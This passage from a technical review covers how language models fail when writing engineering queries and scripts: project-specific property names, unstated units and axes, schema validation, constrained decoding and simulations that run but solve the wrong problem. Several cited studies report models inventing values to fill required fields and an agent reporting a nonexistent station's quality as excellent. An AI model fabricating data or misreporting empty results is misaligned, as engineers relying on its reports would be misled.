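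Some of the expected answers do not mean the same thing as the term in the query. The test counts StrengthGrade as the right property for a timber beam's durability class, although durability concerns decay, not strength. It also accepts a fan's discharge velocity for its airflow, and the voltage of railway axle-counting equipment for the voltage of a sensor. Counting these three as wrong would lower the first-place score to about 82%.

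Lamsal and Zlatanova did not test whether a language model then produced correct answers. Their method searches definitions in the standard, so it cannot find a custom property such as Breite or reveal that a file contains "2HR". In the wall example, it would supply the property names that were already correct in the failed script.

### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores data as short statements that connect two things, such as "wall 12 is on storey 2". *Enabling Natural Language Access to BIM Models with AI and Knowledge Graphs* (Ibba, Alonso and Reforgiato Recupero, 2025) converts an IFC file into such a graph and uses GPT-4o mini, since superseded, to query it. The model first splits the question into parts and matches each part to object classes in the graph. The system then retrieves the properties and values of those classes and gives them to the model, which writes a query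 in the graph language SPARQL. The system runs the query, and the model turns the results into an answer.

Because the model sees actual values before it writes the query, it can adapt to local wording. When asked for fire-resistant walls, it identified them by the text "(1-hr)" in their labels. In the example, the same approach could find wall 4, whose rating appears only in its type name.

The researchers asked 28 questions about one office building in Barcelona, and a BIM expert judged 16 answers correct, three partly correct and nine wrong. The system correctly answered 11 of the 14 questions about a single type of object, but only five of the 14 that required reasoning across several types. Some failures occurred because the graph lacked the concept in the question. It had no rooms or corridors, so the system couldn't count the rooms on the second floor. When asked for the glazed area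 of windows, the system returned their total area, the nearest property available.

Newer work suggests that the graph contributes little to accuracy. *A Hybrid Framework for Natural Language Querying of IFC Models* (Lamsal, Zlatanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores properties in ordinary database tables and connections between rooms in a graph. The language model, GPT OSS 120B, receives a summary of both, including the property names in the file, and can revise its queries up to five times. On three buildings, it answered 30, 28 and 29 of 30 questions correctly at the first attempt. On the smallest building, a version without the graph database also answered all 30, while a version with tables and only one attempt answered 28. The graph mainly made queries for finding routes shorter.

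The remaining failures show how sensitive such systems can be to wording. When asked "Which doors are exit doors?", the model retrieved all the data on all 102 doors in the office building, but "Which doors can be used to exit the building?" worked. The tests also posed fairly easy naming problems, since they used only three well-known sample files. The system correctly reported that some fire ratings were missing instead of inventing them.

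*A Conversational Multi-Agent Platform for BIM Data Intelligence* (Nourbakhshrezaei, Porther and Jadidi, 2026) reports that its system correctly answered a query much like the one for two-hour walls, finding all 12 columns with a fire rating above two hours. But the paper doesn't report how the ratings were written in the file, and it lists inconsistent naming as a limit on accuracy.

### Inspecting the file before querying it

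The most general remedy is to let the language model look at the file before it decides what to search for. For the six walls, an agent could proceed like this:

1. List the wall classes in the file and count the objects in each.
2. List the properties of those walls whose names or descriptions concern fire.
3. List every distinct value of FireRating with its count, including empty ones.
4. Decide which values mean two hours, and look for ratings in the type names of walls that have none.
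5. Run the filter and report any walls that it could not classify.

It would return walls 1, 2 and 3, add that wall 4 probably qualifies because of its type name, and ask whether wall 5 is external. The model that wrote the failed script could do all of this.

Hellin and colleagues measured the benefit of this approach on 514 test questions about IFC files from 21 projects. When GLM 4.7 could write only one script and had to answer or decline after seeing the output, its accuracy was 19.1%. When it could keep writing scripts and reading their output, its accuracy rose to 56.0%. A smaller model, GLM 4.5 Air, reached 25.7% with multiple scripts, which was better than GLM 4.7 with one.

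Repeated attempts also help with coding errors and geometry, so not all of this gain comes from resolving names. On the 72 questions that asked for a stored property, where names matter most, accuracy rose from 23.9% to 55.6%. Access to IfcOpenShell's documentation made no measurable difference to the larger model. Ready-made tools didn't help it either, and hand-written ones reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 15.4%. Hellin and colleagues suggest that tools are built on assumptions about how data is organised, which fail when files are organised differently.

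Exploration increased the share of all questions that received a faulty answer from about 26% to 37%, which the accuracy figures don't show. The share rose because the model declined to answer only about 7% of the questions with exploration, compared with 55% with one script. An answer counts as faulty if it is unsupported, incomplete, irrelevant or unclear about its sources. Some of these answers would still be useful, but an engineer who relies on the model would have more bad ones to catch.

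Consistent files also help. Accuracy varied from 25% to 90% between projects, and student projects that had been through a checking program scored notably higher than most others of similar size. The researchers did not test this systematically, and the student files may have been simpler in other ways.

### Names that only the project team knows

Inspecting the file doesn't help when it doesn't contain an explanation of the term. If an office writes "Type B" in the FireRating field and everyone there knows this means two hours, the agent has to learn that from a document or a person. Users may mention such facts once, in a conversation weeks before the query.

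*IFCMemoryBench* tests whether agents remember project information of this kind, but not naming conventions specifically. It contains 143 questions on 19 projects, and each answer depends on facts scattered across 25 to 40 earlier chat sessions. With Grok 4.3 as the agent, the best memory system answered 32.4% of the questions correctly when it had to select what to store from ordinary conversations. When the prompt included every earlier message from the user, accuracy was 83.2%. Memory systems often stored facts incompletely, and sometimes recorded that information was missing from the building model even though the user had supplied it.

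The model could evidently use the facts when it had them, so its main weakness was in storing and finding them. For names, the team can simply write a short glossary instead, with entries such as "Type B = REI 120", for the interface to include in every prompt.

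## Units, axes and other unstated conventions

A glossary can record that "Type B" means REI 120, but numbers also depend on unstated conventions. A language model can put the user's number in the right field and still produce the wrong wall if the software uses a different unit. The numbers for positions and loads also depend on which way an axis points and where zero is. The software's documentation may state these conventions, but the user's sentence and the finished script usually don't.

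### A wall 140 feet thick

The NADIA-S prompt specifies each layer's thickness in millimetres "with exact values without units", so the JSON for the example wall contains the number 140 with no unit. Revit stores lengths in feet, according to Autodesk's table of base units. Autodesk's *CompoundStructureLayer.Width Property*, from the 2026 API documentation, describes a layer's width as a number without giving its unit. Users can't change the stored unit, according to a reply in the forum thread *How to get the Length units of the currently opened Revit file*. A file's unit settings only control how Revit displays numbers, so an architect who sees millimetres on the screen can't tell from the display that Revit stores the lengths in feet.

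A foot is 304.8 mm, so the correct value is 140/304.8 ≈ 0.459. If a program passed on 140 without converting it, the concrete would be 140 ft thick, or about 42.7 m. This example is hypothetical, and NADIA-S's Revit code may well do the conversion. Autodesk's *UnitUtils Class* lists an API function for it, ConvertToInternalUnits.

Revit might reject a wall with a layer 42.7 m thick, since Autodesk's *CompoundStructure.SetLayerWidth Method* lists an error for a width that "is not valid". The NADIA-S check for concrete would accept it, because its only limit is a minimum of 100 mm. For timber, Lee and colleagues set a range of 140 to 190 mm. The program would catch the error if it measured the finished wall in Revit, but if it read the JSON instead, it would find 140 and pass the wall.

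An error this large is easy to see. A unit error in the thermal conductivity in the same JSON would be more dangerous because it is harder to notice. Revit combines feet with metric units, so it stores force, for example, in kg·ft/s². By the same rule, it stores conductivity in kg·ft/(s³·K), and the concrete's 2.3 W/(m·K) should become about 7.5. An unconverted 2.3 would mean 0.70 W/(m·K), an ordinary value for brick. The wall would look right, and only the heat-loss calculation would be wrong.

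### Solvers that accept any consistent units

Some programs, such as Abaqus, have no built-in system of units to convert to. Users must enter bare numbers in consistent units, according to Abaqus' *Units*. Units are consistent if the formulas of mechanics hold without conversion factors. With metres, kilograms and seconds, for example, force = mass × acceleration gives newtons. An engineer who measures in millimetres and still wants newtons has to change the unit of mass to the tonne, because one newton accelerates 1,000 kg at 1 mm/s². Density must then be in tonnes per cubic millimetre.

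Steel has a density of 7,850 kg/m³, which is 7.85 × 10⁻⁹ in a model that uses millimetres, tonnes and seconds. A language model could easily write 7.85 × 10⁻⁶, the density in kilograms per cubic millimetre, and make the part 1,000 times too heavy. If the simulation only computes stresses under a fixed external force, the results are still correct because they don't depend on density. But the error stays in the file and affects the results once someone adds gravity or calculates vibrations. Natural frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of mass, so a part that should vibrate at 100 Hz would come out at about 3.2 Hz.

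Abaqus can't reject 7.85 × 10⁻⁶ as a wrong density for steel, because it is the correct value in another consistent set of units, based on millimetres, kilograms and milliseconds. The option for declaring units described in Abaqus' *UNIT SYSTEM* doesn't help either, because it only serves exchange with other programs and has no effect on the simulation. American users face a further problem, since handbooks often give densities already multiplied by the acceleration due to gravity. If a language model copied such a figure into a simulation in inches, the part would be about 386 times too heavy.

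Sierra/SM, a solver from Sandia National Laboratories, also has no fixed units except the radian for rotations, according to Sandia's *Consistent Units*. Revit stores angles in radians too. If a request to rotate a wall by 90 degrees reaches Revit without conversion, the wall rotates by 90 radians, which is 14 full turns plus about 117 degrees, and no error message appears.

### Directions, frames and starting points

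Sign conventions differ between fields. Structural engineers usually count tension as positive, while soil engineers count compression as positive. If a language model reverses a load in a linear elastic simulation, every displacement changes direction, but the von Mises stress, which engineers usually compare with the strength of steel, stays the same, so a plot of it would look correct. For concrete, which is far weaker in tension than in compression, the direction of the load could determine whether a beam cracks.

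Axes cause similar trouble in CAD scripts. CadQuery, the library that ProCAD uses, extrudes a shape at right angles to the plane on which the script draws it. A positive extrusion goes toward +Z from the XY plane but toward −Y from the XZ plane, because the plane's two axes and the extrusion direction must form a right-handed system. Suppose a plate fills the space from y = 0 to y = 10 mm, and a script tries to drill it by extruding a 10 mm cylinder from the XZ plane and subtracting it. The cylinder runs from y = 0 to y = −10 mm and misses the plate, which is left without a hole. CadQuery raises no error, since subtracting a shape that doesn't overlap is a legal operation. *ASSEMCAD* (2026), which describes a system for generating assemblies from text, lists this mistake among its recurring failures, where it results in an axle that passes through solid material.

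Argument order can reverse a direction too. *BenchCAD* (2026), a benchmark for CAD programs, describes a rotation in which GPT-4o swapped the first two arguments. In CadQuery, these are the two points that define the axis, so swapping them turns the part the other way. The benchmark's cue for this type of failure is that the program runs but the part has the wrong bounding box (the smallest box that encloses it). This cue can miss a reversed turn, because a bracket rotated by −90 degrees about the centre of its box has the same bounding box as one rotated by 90 degrees.

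The order of layers is also a convention. Revit lists a wall's layers from the exterior inward, but those of floors, roofs and ceilings from the top down. A program that listed a floor's layers from the bottom up would build them in reverse order.

A local coordinate is measured from a parent object, and a global one is measured from the project's origin. If the second storey is 3 m above the ground and a window sits 0.9 m above that storey's floor, the window's height is 0.9 m locally and 3.9 m globally. Entering 3.9 in the local field puts the window 6.9 m above the ground. *Embodied CAD* (2026) identifies mixed coordinate frames as one of four recurring failures of its CAD agent, especially in mirrored or rotated features. Its system saves snapshots of intermediate states, which help diagnose errors, such as a post at the wrong height, before later operations hide them.

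*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer et al., 2026) describes MecEng, a benchmark that includes a clear test of reference levels. Language models first built a table whose origin was at the centre of its top plate, and then had to stand it on the ground. With illustrative figures of 0.70 m for the leg height and 0.04 m for the plate thickness, the correct offset is 0.70 + 0.02 = 0.72 m. Many models raised the table by the leg height alone, which in this example would sink the feet 2 cm into the ground.

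The models built the table correctly in more than half of their attempts but completed the whole task in 32.5% on average. At least a third of the attempts with a correct table therefore failed at the assembly stage, though perhaps not all for this reason.

### What a dimension check catches

Dimensional analysis rests on the rule that only quantities of the same kind can be added or equated. OpenFOAM applies this rule automatically. Each physical quantity in its input files has a list of seven exponents, one each for mass, length, time, temperature, amount of substance, electric current and luminous intensity. Velocity, in metres per second, is [0 1 -1 0 0 0 0]. If an equation adds two terms with different lists, OpenFOAM stops with an error.

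OpenFOAM's dimension check catches some errors in pressure but misses others. Its solvers for incompressible flow generally use pressure divided by density, in m²/s², which input files write as [0 2 -2 0 0 0 0]. If a user specifies a pressure of 5,000 Pa for water, which has a density of 1,000 kg/m³, the file should contain 5. If the language model writes 5,000 with the dimensions of ordinary pressure, [1 -1 -2 0 0 0 0], the program stops. But if it writes 5,000 with the dimensions the solver expects, the program runs with a pressure 1,000 times too high.

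One common remedy is to copy the dimensions from a similar case. *SwarmFoam* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts dimensional mismatches among the causes of configuration errors and instructs the language model to copy dimensions in this way. Copying removes the mismatch but does not convert the value.

Millimetres and feet are both lengths, so a dimension check also can't tell them apart and would pass the 140 ft wall. Coordinates in OpenFOAM's mesh files have no listed dimensions and are in metres unless the file sets a scale factor, so a channel 1,200 mm long becomes 1.2 km long if the model writes 1200 and omits the factor. The check also misses reversed signs, swapped axes and wrong values in the right unit. In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, Chiang and He (2026) found only after 13 further prompts that a gas velocity was 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s.

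### How often these errors occur

MecEng provides the most detailed error counts. In its rigid-body part, each language model wrote 1,000 simulations for the program Exudyn, covering mechanisms such as pendulums and simple vehicles. The evaluator checked whether the parts and connections matched those in simulations written by experts and, if they did, compared every parameter. The table shows the average number of tasks per 1,000 with each type of error, for five open-weight models released in 2025 and 2026.

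| Type of error | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of connection points | 41.6 | 13.2 |
| Mass and inertia | 40.6 | 9.6 |
| Joints and springs, including axes | 40.2 | 28.4 |
| Initial velocities | 30.0 | 23.6 |
| Starting position and rotation | 22.6 | 4.6 |
| Gravity and loads | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Other | 37.8 | 42.2 |

Without reasoning, each of the first three types of error affected about 4% of tasks. These figures include more than convention errors, since a wrong mass or inertia usually came from choosing the wrong body shape. They exclude simulations whose structure was already wrong. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 91.4% of the tasks entirely right. It also uncovered about as many human errors in the task descriptions and reference simulations as it made, so experts evidently make mistakes of this sort too.

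The example task that Gerstmayr and colleagues publish gives its values in kilograms and metres, so no units need converting. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) tested a task that does require conversion. Eight models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. The hardest of three prompts specified a niobium projectile travelling at 2 km/s. Under its unit setting for metals, LAMMPS measures length in ångströms (10⁻¹⁰ m) and time in picoseconds (10⁻¹² s), so the speed should be 20. Models frequently wrote 2000, the figure in metres per second, which makes the projectile 100 times too fast.

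Only one of the 80 scripts for this prompt was fully correct. Most of the others had several faults, including wrong regions and wrongly specified forces between atoms. The researchers did not count unit errors separately.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) classifies the errors in 766 imperfect simulation programs. In 12.5% of them, the equations and conditions were right and only coefficients or material values were wrong. Another 32.8% combined wrong coefficients with structural errors. Unit mistakes would fall into these two groups, but the paper does not separate them from other wrong numbers. An automatic comparison of the programs' structure gave those with only wrong values an average score of 0.94 out of 1, so it would have missed nearly all of their errors.

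By contrast, *CMPhysBench* (2025) found that unit errors made up less than 2% of models' errors on written problems in condensed matter physics. This suggests that models can handle units and make unit errors mainly when they aren't given a program's convention, although the two kinds of test differ too much to prove it. None of these studies isolates the rate of unit errors in generated engineering scripts, so it is still unknown.

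### Remedies

More reasoning is the easiest remedy to try. In MecEng it cut errors in mass and inertia, starting positions and connection points by factors of three to five. But errors in joints and initial velocities fell much less, and the models produced up to 21 times as much text. Overall success rose by 5 to 9 percentage points for three models and fell by about 4 for the other two, both Qwen models.

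Holbrook and colleagues tested an automatic checker that a language model could call while writing a LAMMPS script. It checked the syntax and ran the first ten steps of the simulation. It came with a guide to common mistakes, which included an instruction to look up unit conventions in the official documentation when in doubt. With this help, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct scripts in five of six runs, including one for the projectile. That is a very small sample, and the first drafts already passed most of the checks, so the checker itself may have contributed little.

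The sixth script passed every automated check even though its simulation box was 3.3 times too large in each direction, or about 36 times too large in volume. Sonnet had multiplied the dimensions an extra time by the spacing of the niobium atoms, about 3.3 ångströms. Only a person who examined the results or looked at a picture of the system would have noticed the error.

*ASSEMCAD* is stricter about axes and requires an explicit x direction. Without one, the software may choose the local axes itself on a sloping face, so an offset can move a part in an unexpected direction. The system also checks the geometry where parts connect, which catches the missing hole.

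For units, the language model shouldn't have to do the conversion at all. If a user asks for a 6-inch wall, a prompt like the one in NADIA-S requires the model to write 152.4. A bare 6 would still be schema-valid and would mean 6 mm. A schema could ask for the number and its unit separately:

```
"thickness": { "value": 6, "unit": "in" }
```

Ordinary code can then convert this to 0.5 ft for Revit, and a reviewer can compare the entry directly with the user's sentence. No one seems to have published a test of how many errors this prevents.

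When a solver accepts numbers without units, a program can check several values together. The speed of sound in a thin steel bar is the square root of stiffness divided by density, about 5,000 m/s. With the correct values in millimetres and tonnes, the formula gives a matching 5.05 × 10⁶ mm/s. With the density that was 1,000 times too high, it gives 160 m/s, less than half the speed of sound in air. The check requires only the name of the material and the units the engineer meant to use.

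## Output in the right format and why it can still fail

A schema with separate fields for a number and its unit helps only if the language model's output follows it. Developers can ask for a format in the prompt, use function calling, or enforce the format while the model generates its output. Each method controls the output's format, and enforcement can also keep a value within a range, but none can determine whether a value such as 140 is the one the user meant.

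### Three ways to get a format

The simplest method is to describe the format in the prompt, as NADIA-S does. The model usually follows the description, but nothing prevents it from omitting a bracket or adding text around the data. Yang and colleagues found that stray labels such as "bash" at the top of generated OpenFOAM files were a significant cause of failed simulations, so their system removes them in a separate cleaning step.

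In function calling, the feature behind tool calls, each function's schema shows the model which arguments it takes. But *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) points out that models still generate the argument values freely and benchmarks check them only coarsely.

Constrained decoding enforces the format. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. A separate program keeps track of what the format allows at that point, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the rest:

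p′(token) = p(token)/Z if the format allows the token, and 0 if it doesn't,

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose a model has just written "thickness": and is about to write the value. The probabilities below are invented, and each value counts as one token.

| Next value | No constraint | Must be a number | Must be a number of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
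| "140 mm" | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 | 15% | 20% | 0% |

Requiring a number makes the right answer more likely, but it also makes the out-of-range answer 14 more likely, because rescaling raises the probability of every remaining option. Only a range limit excludes 14. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, call limits on a value's type, length or range "validity constraints". Format constraints enforce only the structure, such as brackets and field names.

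Enforcing the format makes a model's output much more likely to be readable by software. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models with four formats, including JSON. The output was valid 55.7% of the time when the prompt only asked for the format and 92.2% of the time when constrained decoding enforced it. Enforced output can still be invalid, for example when a model reaches its length limit before it writes the last bracket.

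### What validation rejects and accepts

A developer can also validate the output after the model has finished, by running a program that compares it with the schema. This schema describes one layer of the example wall:

```
{ "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "material": { "type": "string" },
    "layer_type": { "enum": ["Structure", "Insulation", "Finish"] },
    "thermal_conductivity": { "type": "number" },
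    "thickness": { "type": "number" } },
  "required": ["material", "layer_type",
               "thermal_conductivity", "thickness"] }
```

The correct concrete layer has a thickness of 140 and a conductivity of 2.3. The table shows what happens if the model changes one thing.

| Change to the concrete layer | Validator's result |
|---|---|
| No thickness field | Rejected: missing field |
| "thickness": "140 mm" | Rejected: text instead of a number |
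| "layer_type": "Load-bearing" | Rejected: not in the list |
| "thickness": 14 | Accepted |
| "thickness": -140 | Accepted |
| "thermal_conductivity": 1.35 | Accepted |

The last value is the hardest to notice, because 1.35 is a normal conductivity for a lighter concrete. If the user never mentioned conductivity, the model made it up, and the validator has nothing to compare it with.

A stricter schema could catch more errors by requiring structural layers to be at least 100 mm thick. The minimum should not apply to finishes, since 12.5 mm is right for gypsum board. This rule would reject a structural layer of 14 mm but still accept one of 104 mm.

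A limit can also exclude a correct value. If a user asks for a thin concrete panel of 80 mm, a validator with a 100 mm minimum reports an error, and someone can correct the rule. Constrained decoding with the same minimum prevents the model from writing 80, so it writes another number and no error appears. Ranges with exceptions are therefore safer to check after generation than to enforce in the decoder.

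*Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) sorts the parameter errors models make in function calls to general APIs into three kinds. For o1-mini, a 2024 model, 54.5% of these errors were incorrect parameters, 28.5% were missing ones and 17.0% were extra ones. A strict schema can reject extra parameters and missing required ones, but it catches an incorrect value only if the value also has the wrong type or falls outside the schema's allowed list or range.

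### Required fields that have no "unknown" option

The wall request didn't include a conductivity, but the schema requires a number for it. Leaving the field out would match the request but make the output invalid, and constrained decoding prevents the model from leaving it out. To produce valid output, the model has to supply a number that the request didn't contain.

*PhantomFill* (2026) tested this effect outside engineering, using questions that no evidence could answer, such as how customers felt about something. When the schema required a field and offered no way to report missing evidence, GPT-5.5 and all nine open-weight models invented an answer every time. When every field also accepted "insufficient_evidence", GPT-5.5 always used it, but the nine open-weight models still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet did so in 90%. Schemas therefore need an "unknown"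 option, but many models often don't use it.

The type of field also affects whether a model makes up an answer. GPT-5.5 picked a sentiment from a closed list in all 20 trials but never invented a customer quote, because it could write a disclaimer in the text field. A conductivity field that accepts only numbers doesn't allow a disclaimer, so it probably carries the same risk as a closed list.

The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting structured data from images, tells models to fill a missing required field with the schema's default, the first value listed for that field, or a placeholder such as "#". This keeps the output valid, which is reasonable for a test of formatting. In an engineering interface that lists materials alphabetically, the same rule could assign aluminium to a wall when the user hasn't specified a material.

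The schema could allow the wall layer's conductivity to be either a number or null, JSON's marker for no value. A safer design would leave conductivity out of the schema and have ordinary code look it up once the material is known.

### From readable output to a finished run

An output can be valid in several senses, and each row of this table demands more than the one above it.

| Level | Example of a failure |
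|---|---|
| It parses | A bracket is missing |
| It satisfies the schema | The thickness is text |
| Its references exist | The material isn't in the project library |
| It executes | The script stops with an error |
| It completes | The script ends, but the solver never ran |

A program can check the first two levels from the output and the schema alone. Checking references requires the project's data, and the last two levels usually require running the software, which can take hours for a large simulation.

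*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a manufacturing system in which a Qwen3-32B agent had twelve analysis tools whose parameters accepted any text. When asked about faults at the bonding station, the agent searched for BOND-1, a station that didn't exist. The query returned no rows, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a controlled test of 72 tool calls with free-text parameters, the model invented 43% of the identifiers. The remedy, as with the department names in *SilentProbe*, is to list the real values in the schema.

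A high rate of valid output is also a poor guide to whether the content is correct. *VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao et al., 2026) describes a system that reads a structural drawing, writes a JSON description of it, and then generates an Abaqus script. The system's descriptions scored 0.90 for conforming to the schema but only 0.60 for detecting supports and other boundary conditions. Among the models tested on their own, GPT-4o conformed to the schema more often than Gemini 3 Pro (0.58 against 0.42) but scored lower overall for reading the drawing (0.60 against 0.64).

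### Where Abaqus scripts fail

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the failures of general-purpose models that wrote Abaqus scripts. Lifecycle errors accounted for 45% of the failures. Typically, the script defined the whole simulation but never called job.submit(), which starts the solver, or never waited for the job to finish. Such a script can end without an error message and leave no results file. Another 30% of failures involved methods that don't exist in the Abaqus API, such as mesh.EdgeArray. The remaining 25% came from unsafe changes to the program's state. For example, scripts often tried to start over by deleting "Model-1", which Abaqus often protects, and the run crashed.

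These percentages are weak evidence. The paper doesn't give the number of failures behind them, and they fit poorly with its table of scores, in which three of the four general-purpose models got full marks for the job lifecycle and the fourth got half. The scores for execution safety are all multiples of 0.25, which is consistent with as few as four test cases. The same table suggests a more serious problem. None of the four models scored above 0.39 for including the loads, and a script without the right loads can pass every level in the table above.

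### Where OpenFOAM cases fail

An OpenFOAM simulation depends on several files that must agree with one another. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write all of them, typically six or seven files with 300 to 600 lines in total. The basic set has 110 cases, made by varying values such as inlet velocity in 11 OpenFOAM tutorials. The table shows results for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. It was tested with a single prompt and with Foam-Agent, a system that can retrieve files from similar simulations and can review error messages and try again.

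| Set-up | Ran | Ran and was accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Retrieval only | 37.3% | 20.0% |
| Review only | 47.3% | 24.5% |
| Retrieval and review | 83.6% | 33.6% |

A result counted as accurate if the sum of its squared errors was at most 10% of the sum of the squared reference values. This is a fairly generous standard, since it allows a typical deviation of about 32% (the square root of 0.10). With a limit of 1%, which allows a typical deviation of 10%, the best set-up's success rate falls from 33.6% to 26.4%.

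Files can look right and still not run. With a single prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest score of the six models, 0.905 out of 1, for how closely its folders and files matched the reference structure, but none of its 110 cases ran.

Somasekharan and colleagues list five common causes of failed runs:

- The boundary conditions name a boundary that the mesh doesn't contain.
- A required file is missing.
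- A required keyword, such as the scheme for calculating a flux, isn't properly defined.
- The calculation becomes unstable, for example because the time step is too long.
- The mesh has faults such as badly skewed cells or missing faces.

Checking each file separately isn't enough, because files that are correct on their own can still be inconsistent with each other. For example, the same boundary might be named "inlet" in the mesh file and "left" in the velocity file. Retrieval mainly prevented missing properties and undefined keywords, while review mainly fixed inconsistencies between files. This is probably why using both worked so much better than using either alone.

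Yang and colleagues counted the errors that their system, SwarmFoam, encountered while correcting its own OpenFOAM files. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 21 of 25 cases within the limit of 20 correction rounds. Configuration errors made up 44.9% of errors when the request was only text and 71.1% when it included an image. These were wrong or missing settings for the solver, the initial and boundary conditions, or the physical properties. Syntax errors, missing files and faulty geometry were separate categories.

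These are shares of errors rather than of failed cases, so a few cases that fail repeatedly can skew them. Two text cases and two image cases never ran to completion, and each could have contributed up to 20 errors. Still, in both groups, constrained decoding with a general OpenFOAM grammar would not prevent most of the errors in the largest category.

### Whether strict formats make answers worse

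Constrained decoding might also make answers less accurate, because a model that has to begin with a bracket and a field name has less room to work out the answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes this risk for small models, which may need to write down intermediate steps that a rigid schema has no place for. The model can then give a wrong answer that still fits the schema. The tests of this effect come from outside engineering, and their results differ on its size and cause.

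*The Format Tax* separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. On mathematics, science and logic questions, the six open-weight models averaged 61.5% when they answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost nothing from the request.

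GPT-5.4 nano did badly when the decoder enforced formats other than JSON. Its accuracy on the mathematics questions fell by 59 points with XML, because it often filled the answer field with a phrase such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The grammar allows this because it accepts any text in that field.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) found the opposite pattern. Asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The loss evidently depends on the model, so developers have to measure it on the one they intend to use.

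Nguyen and colleagues argue that enforcing the output format is harmless in itself. They tested open models from 2024 to 2026 on arithmetic, competition mathematics and letter puzzles, and kept the prompt and expected format the same with and without enforcement. Constrained decoding consistently matched or beat unconstrained decoding. Validity constraints, such as requiring exactly four letters, helped most, with gains of up to 17.4%.

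They also prove that enforcement can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the reasoning before it stays the same and the constraint allows that answer. The decoder divides the probability of each token in the correct answer by Z, which is at most 1, so that probability can only stay the same or rise. In the thickness example, it rises from 0.60 to 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

The opposite results are possible despite the proof, for two reasons. The proof doesn't cover formats that cut the model's reasoning short. It also assumes a right answer in the wrong format is scored as wrong, whereas *The Format Tax* searched malformed output for the answer and gave credit for it, which reduces the benefit of enforcing the format. The stricter scoring is more realistic for engineering software, since Revit can't build a wall from an unreadable file.

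Both sides find that models do better if they reason first and format afterwards. *The Format Tax* made 72 comparisons with direct formatting. Having a model answer freely and then convert its answer gave significantly better results in 42 of them and worse results in two. Letting it reason in a hidden scratchpad gave better results in 43 but worse results in 11. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) combines reasoning and formatting in one pass by turning on the format constraint only when the model starts its final answer. All of the output was valid, and the method used only 5 to 20 extra tokens. But when the constraint turned on too early, accuracy on arithmetic problems fell by over 30%.

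Function calls may behave differently, and *The Format Tax* warns against applying its results to them. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) tested tool selection with ten models in customer service and mental health scenarios. The models chose exactly the right tools in 69.1% of trials with ordinary JSON tool calls and in 87.5% when they wrote "yes" or "no" beside each tool in plain text. But in the plain-text version, the models were also told to think first and had to consider every tool, so the format may account for only part of the gain. The tools also took no arguments, whereas a function that creates a wall needs several.

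### Free scripts or a fixed set of functions

Zhang and colleagues chose free scripts because scripts allow a wider range of actions. They criticise systems that only fill values into ready-made templates, because these can't represent most non-standard structures.

Fixed functions are easier to check because a validator can test every argument before anything runs. They would also prevent most of the failures in the *VFEAgent* classification. A function called run_analysis can submit the job and wait for it, so the model can't leave out either step. A validator rejects any function name that isn't on the list, and the developer can leave out a function that deletes "Model-1". But fixed functions don't stop the model from passing the wrong load.

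Checking a script in advance is harder, because no program can determine in general what an arbitrary script will do without running it. Before a run, VFEAgent searches the script for the calls that start and end the job and for forbidden deletions. This would catch a script with no job.submit(), but perhaps not a script whose job.submit() is in a branch that never runs. VFEAgent then runs the script in a separate folder, so that the script can't overwrite another task's files, and sends any errors back to the model for repair.

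The two approaches scored almost the same in the IFC tests by Nithyanantham and colleagues, so the choice depends mostly on how varied the work is and how much damage an unchecked action could do. An interface can also combine them by using functions for routine operations and running scripts on a copy of the file for everything else.

VFEAgent combines them in the opposite order, starting with a freely written script and switching to a rule-based template if repeated repairs fail. It never needed the template in the published tests of script generation, so those tests don't show how well the fallback works. Script generation is most likely to fail on unusual structures, which a template for standard structures is also least likely to fit.

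## Runs that finish with a wrong result

A simulation can pass schema validation, run to the end and write its results, but solve a different physical problem from the one the user described. The software doesn't flag the mismatch, so the user has to notice it. Recent tests suggest that such runs are common, and a study of one beginner's work shows why they are hard to spot.

### Benign, loud and silent errors

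Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, sort errors by how much harm they do and how easy they are to detect:

- Benign errors are small departures from the request that leave the results valid.
- Loud errors stop the run or produce an obviously impossible result.
- Silent errors let the run finish with plausible numbers that are physically wrong.

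Their example is the time step in a simulation of moving atoms. A program such as LAMMPS advances the simulation a few femtoseconds at a time (1 fs is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Suppose the user asks for a step of 2 fs.

| Time step in the script | What happens | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fs | The run takes twice as many steps, but the physics is right | Benign |
| 3 fs | The run finishes, but the thermodynamics is wrong | Silent |
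| 10 fs | The run crashes | Loud |

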